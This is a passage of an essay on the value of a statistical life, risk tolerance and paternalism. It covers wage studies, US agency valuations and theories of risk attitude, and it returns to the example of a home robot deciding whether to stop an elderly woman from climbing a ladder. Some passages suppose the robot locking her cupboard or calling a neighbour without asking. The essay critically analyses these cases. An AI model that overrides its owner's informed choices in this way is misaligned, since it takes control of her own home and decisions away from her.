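For a risk of ten micromorts, the three amounts are the same to the nearest dollar. For a one-in-ten risk, such as a very dangerous operation, multiplying the risk by the VSL gives a poor estimate of what she would pay or accept. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) similarly treats willingness to pay as proportional to risk when the risk is small, but not when the payment would take up a substantial part of a year's income.

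### Estimating it from pay, surveys and purchases

Nobody can observe *u* and *v*, so economists estimate the VSL from what people do or from what they say they would do. The most widely cited studies use wages. If two jobs are otherwise alike, the more dangerous one should pay more, because otherwise workers would choose the safer one. A researcher collects data on a large number of workers, assigns each one the rate of fatal accidents in the worker's industry or occupation, and fits an equation that in outline is

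wage = *α* + *β*₁ × personal characteristics + *β*₂ × job characteristics + *γ*₁ × risk of death + *γ*₂ × risk of injury + error.

Personal characteristics include education, experience and age, and job characteristics include the industry and how physically demanding the work is. The coefficient *γ*₁ is the extra pay that goes with extra risk of death when the other variables in the equation are held constant. If workers with an additional 1-in-10,000 annual risk earn $1,420 a year more, the VSL is $14.2 million. Viscusi and Aldy reviewed more than 60 such studies from ten countries and found that the American ones typically gave a VSL between $4 million and $9 million.

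The main weakness is that jobs differ in many ways besides danger. People buy more safety as they get richer, so the best-paid jobs are often also the safest, and a simple comparison can make danger appear to lower pay. Any omitted influence on wages can distort *γ*₁. More recent studies reduce the problem by following the same workers as they change jobs.

Risk has also been hard to measure. Several early studies used insurance figures that counted all deaths among people in an occupation, including those unrelated to work, which made acting look like one of the most dangerous jobs. Since 1992 the US government has compiled a full census of fatal injuries at work, which is a much better measure. But even if the death rate is exactly right, workers may believe it is higher or lower. If roofers think their work is half as dangerous as it is, they will ask for half the extra pay they would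 want if they knew the true risk. The researcher's estimate of their VSL will then be half what it should be, because the researcher has mistaken a low perception of risk for a high tolerance of it.

A survey can avoid that mistake by telling people the risk. The researcher describes a hazard and how likely it is to kill them, offers an imaginary product or programme that would lower the risk by a stated amount, and asks what they would pay for it. Dividing the average answer by the reduction in risk gives the VSL. Surveys can also cover risks that nobody buys or sells. But the payment is imaginary, so respondents may offer money they would never spend.

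A more puzzling problem is that survey answers often barely change with the size of the risk. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk should pay close to $500 to remove one five times as large. If respondents offer $120 instead, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second implies $2.4 million, and the researcher can't tell from the answers which is right. The Department of Transportation concludes that, despite procedural safeguards, surveys have not consistently produced answers that rise in proportion to risk. Respondents may be expressing how much they care about safety in general, or they may not feel much difference between very small numbers. Either way, a robot that asked its owner what she would pay to avoid five micromorts could not rely on her answer as a measure of how much she values avoiding that particular risk.

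Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life from purchases of safety products, which involve real money. They find out what a product costs and how far it lowers the buyer's risk, then work out what the buyer must have been willing to pay. If a $40 bicycle helmet removes four micromorts over its lifetime, a cyclist who buys it only for safety values a micromort at $10 or more. She might have been willing to pay $200, but researchers can't tell that from the purchase. Carlson's figures for the ejection capsule were minimums for the same reason. Helmets also differ in comfort and style, and wearing a seat belt mostly takes time and bother, which researchers have to convert into money. Cars provide better evidence, because buyers can choose among several safety features at different prices.

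### What governments use

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses a figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department updates the guidance every year.

The Department based the 2012 figure only on recent wage studies that used the census of workplace deaths, as a panel of five economists had advised. It found fifteen such studies and averaged the estimates from nine, which ranged from $7.17 million to $12.84 million in 2012 dollars. It left out two others, with estimates of $21.65 million and $36.17 million, as implausibly high. Those two estimates may well be wrong, but including them would have raised the average from about $9.1 million to about $12.7 million, so the official figure depends a good deal on what officials found plausible.

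To bring the figure up to date, the Department uses the formula

VSL*ₜ* = VSL₀ × (*Pₜ*/*P*₀) × (*Iₜ*/*I*₀)^*ε*,

where *P* is the consumer price index, *I* is real income (measured by median weekly earnings), the subscripts 0 and *t* mark the original and the new year, and *ε* is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose by 3.23% and real earnings by 1.79%. The Department sets *ε* at 1, so $9.14 million became 9.14 × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or about $9.6 million. Viscusi and Aldy had estimated *ε* at only 0.5 to 0.6, while some later studies put it well above 1, and the Department chose a value in between. The nine studies report their results in dollars of 1997 to 2003. The figure for 2025 therefore probably reflects choices that workers made about a quarter of a century ago, adjusted for prices and pay but not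 for any change in how people feel about risk.

The Department applies one value to everybody, whatever their age or income, although VSL varies between people. It also asks analysts to repeat their calculations with a lower and a higher value ($5.4 million and $13.4 million in 2015 dollars).

The Department counts an injury as a fraction of a death, based on how much it reduces the quality and length of life. The 2016 fractions run from 0.003 for a minor injury through 0.105 for a serious one to 0.593 for a critical one. At the 2025 value, preventing a serious injury is worth about $1.5 million. The risk of injury can therefore matter more than the risk of death. If one in ten of the estimated 180 falls per million stepladder climbs caused a serious injury, the woman's risk of injury would come to about $27 per climb at the Department's average values. Her risk of death would come to less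 than $9, using the low estimate of 0.6 micromorts.

Australia's official value is A$5.87 million for 2025, less than half the American figure even before converting the currency. The gap may not reflect only how much people in each country value their safety, since official values also depend on which studies a government trusts and how it adjusts them. Estimates from different countries also aren't fully independent. According to *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life*, researchers tend to anchor on American results when judging which values are reasonable enough to publish. The article recommends that other countries start from an American VSL and adjust it for income.

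### The EPA's change in 2026

Clean-air rules depend heavily on the VSL, because they often lower the risk of death slightly for a large number of people. For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how much pollution a rule would remove, how many deaths and illnesses that would prevent, and what those benefits were worth in dollars. In January 2026, in its economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, the EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5) until it was confident enough in the modelling. It would continue to estimate emissions of both pollutants.

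The EPA's main reason was that earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It listed uncertainties about how deaths rise with pollution, whether there is a safe threshold, how to value a death and how to discount future benefits. It especially criticized the shortcut of assigning an average dollar benefit to each ton of pollution removed, because the true benefit depends on weather, local air chemistry and how many people live nearby. The EPA also argued that the uncertainty grows as the air gets cleaner, and it wants to examine whether to treat harm below the legal pollution limits separately from harm above them.

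The agency still counted the rule's effects on industry in dollars, estimating net savings of $33.8 million to $87.0 million between 2025 and 2032 at a 3% discount rate. In a petition to the EPA, the Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups (2026) pointed out that the agency had valued the health benefits of its stricter 2024 proposal at $107 million to $505 million. *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026) puts the top of that range at $670 million. None of these health figures is an estimate for the final rule, which is much weaker and may increase nitrogen oxide emissions in some years.

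The petitioners argue that an agency should respond to uncertainty by disclosing it. The 2024 analysis gave a range of values and explained its basis, and the EPA's outside scientific advisers had called the underlying methods robust. Cost estimates are also uncertain, and the petitioners cite research that found them too high more often than too low. On harm below the legal limits, they cite the EPA's earlier conclusion that the evidence supports a risk of death that rises with exposure to fine particles, with no safe threshold. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, likewise conclude that the agency has departed from economic principles and its own guidelines.

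According to WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, the EPA's press secretary replied that the agency still considers health benefits, even though it doesn't give them a dollar value. The legal effect may also be smaller than some headlines suggested. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that presidents, not Congress, ordered these comparisons of costs and benefits, and that the Clean Air Act generally tells the EPA to set limits on other grounds. Limits for new turbines, for example, depend on what the best proven technology can achieve at reasonable cost. Even so, the lack of a dollar figure for health benefits can influence officials who see one for the cost to industry. Environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's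 *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026).

Most of the uncertainties on the EPA's list concern how many people pollution kills, not what people would pay to reduce their risk. If the VSL were the problem, the agency could have published the expected number of deaths and left out the dollars. Instead, it published tons of pollution, from which a reader learns much less about the harm. The agency fairly objects that single figures look too exact, but that is a reason to publish a range.

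### Is it wrong to put a price on risk?

Many people dislike the idea of the VSL, partly because of its name and partly for reasons that a new name wouldn't address. The economist Trudy Ann Cameron wants to replace the term with people's "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks", so that nobody thinks economists are putting a price on lives.

In 1978 the British economist and philosopher John Broome argued that valuing risks instead of lives doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a bridge project will certainly kill one resident of a city of 100,000, but nobody knows which one. If each resident would accept $142 for a 1-in-100,000 risk, the death counts as a cost of $14.2 million. If the victim's name were known, that person would refuse any sum, as in the last row of the invented table, and the project could never go ahead. One person dies in both cases, and Broome thought it wrong for the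 value of that death to depend on whether we know who will die.

One reply is that the ignorance is real and everyone has to act on it. A woman who drives to the shops accepts a small chance of death without agreeing to die, and it would be odd to call her choice irrational just because she would have stayed at home had she known she would crash. If only the victim's valuation after the fact counted, governments could build hardly any roads, since large projects so often kill somebody. This reply is stronger when the person who bears the risk also chooses it and benefits from it, as the woman on the ladder does. A resident who never uses Broome's bridge neither chooses the risk nor benefits from it, and may reasonably object that what other people would accept in exchange for a risk doesn't amount to her consent.

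In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argue that a worker who takes a dangerous job for extra pay has not consented to breathe a factory's smoke for the same pay per unit of risk, and may have taken the job only because there was nothing better. They also argue that life and health are not commodities, that a dollar figure hides moral questions inside a technical calculation, and that analysts tend to ignore any benefit they can't price.

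Defenders of the VSL answer that a decision can imply a price for a life even if nobody states one, as RAND's economists saw in 1951. If a city declines to spend $1 million on a crossing that would save one life, it has treated that life as worth less than $1 million. Kip Viscusi, a leading researcher on the VSL, adds that pricing can protect things that would otherwise be ignored. He began his career by criticising official analyses of American dams, which favoured construction partly because they left out ecological damage that was difficult to price. Banzhaf also describes a reply from the sociologist Marion Fourcade, who holds that economists are only one voice in a political debate and that the public is entitled to reject pricing as demeaning.

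The EPA's decision gives both sides some support. The agency stopped assigning a dollar value to health but still counted the cost to industry, much as Viscusi would have feared, and environmental groups ended up demanding that the government put a price on lives. But Ackerman and Heinzerling could reply that an agency can easily weaken a case for clean air that depends on a dollar figure by declaring the figure too uncertain to use.

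RAND's Charles Hitch and Roland McKean recommended that analysts avoid pricing lives by showing decision-makers how many lives would be lost and how many dollars spent under each option, without adding the two together. A home robot can often do the same by telling the woman how risky the climb is and letting her judge whether the light is worth it. A manufacturer choosing default settings for thousands of strangers can't hand over the decision as easily, and any threshold it picks will imply some price for their risk.

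## Why an average price of risk does not decide one person's case

A manufacturer that borrows the US Department of Transportation's figure will value every micromort at $14.20, whoever runs the risk. The figure comes from the wages of American workers, who differ widely in what they would pay for safety. The woman in the hall is 85 and has presumably retired, so she isn't in the group that the average describes.

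### How widely the value varies

Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2011), in *Policy Relevant Heterogeneity in the Value of Statistical Life*, estimated the VSL at different levels of pay, using data on 2,036 American men from 1993 to 2001. They used quantile regression, which fits a separate line at each chosen point in the distribution of wages, whereas an ordinary wage equation fits one line through all the workers. The extra pay for danger can therefore differ between the bottom and the top of the distribution. All amounts in the table are in 2001 dollars.

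| Point in the wage distribution | Hourly wage | Deaths at work per 100,000 a year | VSL | Value of one micromort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $8.66 | 7.83 | $3.5 million | $3.46 |
| 25th | $11.71 | 8.20 | $4.9 million | $4.92 |
| Median | $17.16 | 7.68 | $7.6 million | $7.55 |
| 75th | $25.09 | 6.07 | $14.6 million | $14.55 |
| 90th | $36.74 | 3.69 | $22.0 million | $22.04 |

The highest value is more than six times the lowest, but most of the gap comes from differences in pay. The wage at the 90th percentile was more than four times the wage at the 10th. An extra 1-in-100,000 risk of death went with a wage about 0.2% higher at the 10th percentile and 0.3% higher at the 90th, and both estimates are so imprecise that the true percentages could be equal. The men at the top had more money to spend on reducing risk, but they were not clearly more cautious by temperament.

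Aldy and Smyth (2014), in *Heterogeneity in the Value of Life*, simulated the lives of 10,000 people from the age of 20. Each person decided every year how much to work and save, while their wages rose and fell by chance. At 45, people at the 95th percentile would pay about 12 times as much for a given reduction in risk as those at the 5th. The model gives everyone the same utility function, and so the same attitude to risk, which means the spread comes entirely from differences in money. A low VSL is therefore poor evidence of high risk tolerance, and a robot would be wrong to infer from its owner's small pension that she doesn't mind danger.

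The value people place on safety also varies with age. For most of Aldy and Smyth's imaginary people, it rose until middle age and then fell. *Policy Challenges of the Heterogeneity of the Value of Statistical Life* (Viscusi, 2010) reports a similar pattern in wage studies, although the decline late in working life is gradual. Canada has used a VSL 25% lower for people over 65, while the EPA tried a "senior discount" and abandoned it. Wage data can't settle the right figure for a woman of 85. The oldest men in Kniesner and colleagues' data, for example, were 65.

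Wages don't directly show how much risk a worker tolerates, because they depend on what the worker could get as well as what the worker would accept. In *Cigarette Smokers as Job Risk Takers* (2001), Hersch and Viscusi found that smokers choose more dangerous jobs than non-smokers, as one would expect of people who mind risk less. But smokers received less total extra pay for the danger. Greater tolerance can't explain this by itself, since a worker who takes on more risk at the going rate should earn more for it. Smokers also got hurt more often than non-smokers in equally risky jobs. Hersch and Viscusi concluded that employers offer the two groups different terms.

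Car buyers also differ in how much they will pay for safety. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) compared the prices of used American cars built just before and just after their model gained airbags in the 1990s. When airbags were rare, the buyers who valued them most set the price. As airbags became common, sellers had to attract buyers who valued them less, so the fall in price showed how widely valuations differed. A driver's airbag removed about 20 micromorts per year of driving. Depending on the method, the implied VSL in 2010 dollars was $6.6 million to $13.0 million for the median buyer, $7.8 million to $18.5 million at the 75th percentile, and minus $9.6 million to $2.9 million at the 25th. The published version (Rohlfs and colleagues, 2015) put the median at $9 million to $11 million and still found many negative values.

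Taken literally, a negative VSL means that a buyer would pay to be in more danger. Rohlfs and colleagues think it more likely that these buyers distrusted airbags. They had some reason to, because by 1997 the press had reported that airbags could endanger young children and short drivers. The valuation was strange enough for the researchers to suspect that it reflected a belief about risk, but milder distrust would have looked like high risk tolerance.

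### One price or many

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2004), in *Valuing Life*, called it a serious mistake for government agencies to use one VSL for everybody, because the figure is supposed to reflect what people would pay for their own safety. If a poor man would pay $4 to remove a micromort, a rule that makes him pay $14 takes money he would rather spend on something else. Sunstein accepted that this means a lower VSL for programmes that mainly benefit the poor and a higher one for those that mainly benefit the rich.

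Critics find that conclusion unacceptable. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes a "discriminatory two-step" in which an agency adjusts the VSL first for the group that a rule protects and then for that group's age, by counting the years of life its members have left. Both adjustments would lower the VSL for poor pensioners. A low VSL can also result from injustice. In Aldy and Smyth's simulation, white people's VSL at its peak was nearly double that of Black people. Their summary for VoxEU reports that giving Black participants the survival rates of white ones would close less than 10% of the gap, because nearly all of it came from wages. An agency that used the lower figure would protect Black people less because they are paid less.

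This dispute depends partly on who bears the burden of protection. Sunstein had already accepted that a higher value might be right for poor people when others bear the cost of protecting them. Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, concludes that a uniform VSL very probably helps poor people when the government subsidises their safety, but that a regulation may help or harm them depending on who bears its costs. Much of the burden of a locked cupboard falls on the woman herself, who is left with a dark hall and a loss of control over her own home. Sunstein's case for individual values is strongest here, and the fairness objection weakest, because nobody else gives up anything to protect her.

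In April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates products such as furniture and window blinds, adopted a value per statistical life of $13 million for an adult and $26 million for a child, though it used the two values only briefly. CPSC's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) explains that wage studies can't cover children, so the agency relied mainly on surveys of what parents would pay. Five publications put the value for a child at 1.2 to 2.9 times the value for an adult, with a midpoint of about 2. One commissioner welcomed the change because it would make rules to protect children easier to pass (CPSC statement, 2024).

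That was also what opponents disliked about it. In *Is a Child's Life Twice as Valuable as an Adult's?*, Kniesner accused the agency of changing the ground rules to make its policies look better. Two other commissioners called the doubling economically questionable and legally risky in *Joint Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024). The CPSC withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the agency objected that the evidence came from a handful of surveys about deaths from illness, not from products, and that the value of a person's safety would halve on her 18th birthday. It also described the doubling as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how results change under other assumptions, but the 2024 guidance put it in the main estimates. The evidence for a ratio of exactly 2 was thin, but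 none of the five publications put the ratio at 1, so a uniform value is also a guess.

The higher figure for children also differs from an ordinary VSL because it measures what parents would pay to reduce the risk, not the preferences of the children at risk. It is reasonable for parents to decide this for a toddler, but an adult son has no such authority over his mother. Yet he may value her safety more than she does, and he may be the one who buys the robot. A manufacturer that aims to please its customers could easily end up using his valuation of her safety instead of hers.

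### Pricing one climb

Suppose that locking the cupboard would avert 5 micromorts, which is within the range estimated earlier for a single climb. At the average VSL, that is worth 5 × $14.20 = $71. The lock also makes the woman wait in the dark until Sunday for a job she wanted to do herself, and the table assigns a dollar cost to this restriction. It shows the benefit minus the cost for three values of a micromort and three costs of the restriction. It leaves out injuries, which would raise the benefits but not change how the comparison works.

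| Her value of one micromort | Value of the risk averted | If the lock costs her $10 | If it costs her $50 | If it costs her $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $20 | +$10 | −$30 | −$130 |
| $14.20 (average) | $71 | +$61 | +$21 | −$79 |
| $40 | $200 | +$190 | +$150 | +$50 |

If the lock costs her $50, it is worth having at the average value of a micromort, but not if she values a micromort at $4. If it costs her $150, it is not worth having at the average value, but it is if she values a micromort at $40. Manufacturers don't know what the lock costs a particular customer or how much she values a micromort.

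Using the average VSL also treats rich and poor people unequally. Suppose two women with the same attitudes would each accept up to 7.5 micromorts to have the bulb changed today. The first has a small pension and values a micromort at $4, so the bulb is worth $30 to her. The second is well off and values a micromort at $16, so the bulb is worth $120 to her. The climb carries only 5 micromorts, so both would choose to make it. A robot that prices this risk at $71 for both would let the rich woman climb but lock the cupboard to stop the poor woman.

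The mistake is to compare one person's money with another's. She should climb if *v* > *k* × *r*, which is the same as *v*/*k* > *r*, where *v*/*k* is the number of micromorts the bulb is worth to her. Dividing by her own *k* removes the dollars and most of the effect of her income. When a risk falls on the person who chooses it, a robot needs an estimate of how much risk she would accept for this particular benefit, not anybody's VSL. Her decision to fetch the ladder is already some evidence of that.

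### What an informed chooser has already counted

Wherever the table shows a gain, the risk matters more to the woman than the bulb does, so if she knew the risk, she would not climb and the lock would have nothing to prevent. Wherever it shows a loss, she would climb, and the lock would make her worse off by her own standards. So if she knows the facts and acts on her own values, an override can't improve on her choice. A cost-benefit calculation that still favours the lock must be based on somebody else's values, include harm to other people, or assume that she has made an error.

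Even when she has made a mistake, the lock's benefit to her is less than $71. Suppose she values avoiding a micromort at the average $14.20, the bulb is worth $60 to her, and she believes the climb carries 1 micromort when it carries 5. She will climb, though she wouldn't if she knew the true risk. Stopping her averts a risk worth $71 but deprives her of the $60 bulb, so she gains $11. Telling her the true risk would gain her the same $11 and leave the decision with her. The case for an override therefore depends on errors that information won't correct.

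Some misjudged probabilities may be of this kind. Rohlfs and colleagues cite a national survey in which 41% of American adults thought they were less likely than average to die in a car accident, and only 17% thought they were more likely. Some of the 41% were probably too optimistic, but we can't tell from the survey which ones, because a large majority can be safer than average if a minority of reckless drivers face most of the danger. Sunstein describes a deeper difficulty, probability neglect. By his definition, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Sunstein's Knowledge Problem*, people show it when they react about as strongly to a small chance of harm as to a much larger one. Someone like that may understand "5 micromorts" and still act just as she would have for 1 or 50, because she hasn't weighed the probability. But probability neglect can also make people too timid, and a lock doesn't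 help a woman who is needlessly afraid of her ladder.

A person acting from habit may not be judging the risk at all. A woman who has stood on the top step for forty years may have weighed the risk once, at 45, when her balance was good. The risk has changed since then, even if her values haven't. She needs an occasion to think again, and a question from the robot provides one. If she answers that she knows she is less steady now and wants to go up anyway, she is making a decision rather than acting from habit.

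Addiction is the hardest case for the argument. Viscusi and Hersch's *The Mortality Cost to Smokers* (2008) estimates that each pack of cigarettes costs a man $222 in lost life expectancy and a woman $94, in 2006 dollars, if they discount the future at 3% a year. Few smokers would say that a pack gives them $222 worth of pleasure. They might smoke anyway because they care very little about the distant future, since the cost falls below $25 at a discount rate of 15% or more. But Gruber and Kőszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) cites evidence that smokers look for ways to control themselves and underestimate how hard it is to quit. If a smoker is looking for something to stop him, his smoking doesn't show what he prefers on reflection. An override could help him, but its justification would be his own wish to stop, not the average VSL. Changing a light bulb involves no craving, so the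 smoking example lends little support to a lock on the ladder.

### The value of choosing

People may also accept more danger because they choose it. The American engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known claim of this kind in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared deaths per hour of exposure with rough measures of benefit, such as what people spend on an activity. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as those of skiing and hunting, about 1,000 times as great as involuntary risks with the same benefit. If a robot applied this ratio literally to the woman's ladder, the $71 would shrink to 7 cents.

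Nobody should use the ratio that way. Starr assumed that society finds the risks it currently runs acceptable. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, and found that they generally considered current risks too high. Voluntary risks also tend to be familiar and feel controllable, and they seldom kill many people at once, so it is hard to say how much of any difference comes from choice. Skiers are mostly people who enjoy skiing, so they would accept more risk on a slope than other people would, even if they didn't value choice for its own sake.

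Kniesner and colleagues note that many people have argued for a higher value of a statistical life (VSL) for involuntary risks, but that they know of no policymaker who wants a lower one for people who choose large risks, such as smokers. The public, however, seems willing to pay less to protect people they blame for their own danger, according to Viscusi in *The Heterogeneity of the Value of Statistical Life*.

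Two laboratory experiments do much better than Starr could at isolating the value people place on choosing for themselves. In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked them how likely each was to succeed. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

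In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz used a more elaborate method that doesn't depend on stated beliefs. A participant could keep the right to make a decision that affected her own pay or hand it to a partner, and she named the least effort from the partner that would make handing it over worthwhile. Her answer gave the researchers two lotteries, one with control and one without, that she regarded as equally good. Later she put a price on both lotteries with no decision attached. If she had valued control only as a way to earn money, the prices would have matched. On average, participants priced the lottery without control about 17% higher, so they must have valued control itself enough to make up the difference.

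These premiums are far smaller than Starr's ratio, but they could still change the result for the woman who misjudged her climb. She stood to gain $11 from the lock. If control over a $60 decision is worth 8% to 17% of the amount at stake, losing it costs her roughly $5 to $10, which is about half to nearly all of that gain. This estimate extrapolates loosely from games played for modest sums, in which nobody could get hurt. Being locked out of a cupboard in one's own home may well feel worse than letting a partner answer a quiz question, and a robot that locked it every month would impose that loss each time.

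## What risk tolerance is and how much people differ

So far a single number, *k*, has represented the woman's risk tolerance. It is the least benefit she would accept in return for one micromort. Two people can have the same *k* for different reasons. One may dread a broken hip more than most people, while the other may dread it no more than most but give extra weight to whatever could go badly wrong. Knowing the reason helps to predict what each will do when the risk or the stakes change. The reason also affects whether a robot's designer can fairly call someone's caution a mistake.

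### Three explanations of a refused bet

Suppose the woman turns down a bet on a fair coin in which she would win $110 on heads and lose $100 on tails. On average, she would have gained $5 by taking it.

Expected utility theory, from which economists derive the value of a statistical life, explains her refusal by the shape of her utility curve. If each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, winning $110 may add less utility than losing $100 takes away. With the common textbook curve *u*(*w*) = ln *w*, she refuses only if her total wealth is below $1,100. A richer person who refuses must have a much more sharply bent curve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse a coin toss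 between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, even a billion dollars, though hardly anyone is that cautious.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, not by their total wealth, and they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. If losses count double for the woman, the bet is worth 0.5 × 110 − 2 × 0.5 × 100 = −45 to her, and she refuses it whether she is rich or poor.

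Prospect theory also includes probability weighting, in which people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. This makes little difference to a coin toss but could matter a good deal on a ladder. Suppose the woman knows that a climb carries a 180-in-a-million chance of a fall but acts as if the chance were 1 in 1,000, which is between five and six times as high. Telling her the true figure won't help, because she already knows it. An observer would find it hard to tell her apart from someone who has the figure wrong. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) makes the same point about choice experiments, where weighting and plain errors of reasoning can look alike.

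The philosopher Lara Buchak has a different explanation, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out, expected utility can start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. If each dollar is worth the same to the woman, the coin bet comes to −100 + 0.5 × 210 = 5. Buchak replaces the probability *p* with *r*(*p*), where the function *r* describes how much weight a person gives to benefits that she gets only if things go well. For a bet with two outcomes, the formula is

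*REU* = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)],

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, and the woman refuses it even though she values every dollar equally.

Her chance of not falling off the ladder is 0.99982, and its square is 0.99964. The fall therefore gets a weight of 360 in a million, twice its probability. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of any unlikely bad outcome, so her *k* would be about double that of someone who shared her values but followed expected utility theory.

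### The Allais choices

Buchak's theory is more complicated than expected utility theory, so it needs justification. The best-known argument that expected utility is not enough comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. A lottery with 100 tickets can illustrate it. The woman will draw one ticket, and there are four ways of assigning the prizes.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
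|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer A to B, because A guarantees $1 million. Most also prefer D to C, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. No utility curve allows both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring A to B means that *u*($1m) is greater than 0.89 *u*($1m) + 0.10 *u*($5m), so 0.11 *u*($1m) must be greater than 0.10 *u*($5m). Preferring D to C means that 0.11 *u*($1m) must be less than 0.10 *u*($5m).

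Buchak's formula does allow them. If $5 million is twice as good as $1 million and *r*(*p*) = *p*², A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02. Every ticket but one in option B pays at least $1 million, and a person who cares a lot about the worst case will give up the chance of $5 million to avoid the one that pays nothing.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses: give up expected utility theory, call the popular choices irrational, or redescribe the options. A defender of redescription may say that drawing ticket 1 is worse under option B than under option D, because under B the person wins nothing and also feels regret. This preserves expected utility theory, but if people may redescribe outcomes freely, hardly any choice will count as inconsistent. Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, gives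 up expected utility theory instead and argues that a rational person may care about features of the whole gamble, such as its worst outcome. Her critics reply that such a person may make plans that she later abandons, or turn down free information. If a robot offered to tell the woman her true risk, for example, she might refuse, and Buchak's theory would count her refusal as rational. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, find both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory inadequate.

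A means paternalist such as Conly would correct errors that defeat a person's own goals. The extra weight the woman gives to a fall is such an error if expected utility is the only rational standard, but it is simply her attitude to risk if Buchak is right. Philosophers and economists have argued about that standard for over seventy years, so a company that "corrects" its customers' weighting would be taking a side without much authority to do so.

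### Does the attitude itself matter?

Buchak thinks of a risk attitude as a strategy. Two people may want the same things, but one makes sure of getting something decent while the other takes a chance on something excellent. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast this with the view that people care about risk for its own sake. In their example, Pat and Matt equally dislike waiting at airports and missing flights, yet Pat arrives three hours early and Matt only one. They may just have different strategies. But Pat may also hate the stress of arriving with little time to spare, or Matt may see himself as someone who doesn't fuss.

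Clatterbuck and colleagues test the difference with the example of a financial adviser who puts a cautious client's retirement savings into a very risky bet. The bet pays off, and the client ends up with slightly more than safe investments would have earned. She has lost nothing if her caution was only a means to having money, but if she values keeping her savings out of danger, the adviser has deprived her of that safety despite the gain.

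A protective system can do the same in the direction of safety. Suppose the robot sees the woman fetch her ladder and, without asking, calls a neighbour, who changes the bulb within ten minutes without anyone falling. If she was willing to climb only to get light, the robot has found her a better way to get it, but if she values being someone who still does such things herself, it has taken away part of what she wanted from the job.

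Clatterbuck and colleagues connect these views with three policies that the philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes for making risky choices on another person's behalf. Under the first, the chooser may adopt any reasonable risk attitude. Under the second, the chooser must adopt one particular attitude, whoever the other person is. Under the third, which is deference, the chooser must adopt the other person's own attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference follows most naturally if people value their risk attitudes for their own sake, and that the other two policies fit better if a risk attitude is only a strategy.

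The strategy view gives a system less freedom than this suggests. The adviser's bet looks harmless only because it happened to pay off, and a system must choose before it knows the result. Whether a gamble is a good way of getting what the client wants depends on how much a bad result should count against a good one, which her risk attitude settles. An outsider has a stronger case when many small gambles average out, as they do in investing but not with broken hips. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that someone who picks the safest investment every time will very likely retire with less than she could have had.

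### How much people differ

People differ widely in their willingness to take risks. *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) analysed a 2004 survey in which 22,019 adults in Germany rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The average was 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The most common answer was 5, but about 7% chose 0. A separate sample of 450 adults chose between various sure sums and a coin toss for €300 or nothing, with a one-in-seven chance of real payment. About 78% would accept a sure sum below €150, the average value of the toss, while 9% required more than €150. People who rated themselves as more willing to take risks also tended to require a larger sure sum.

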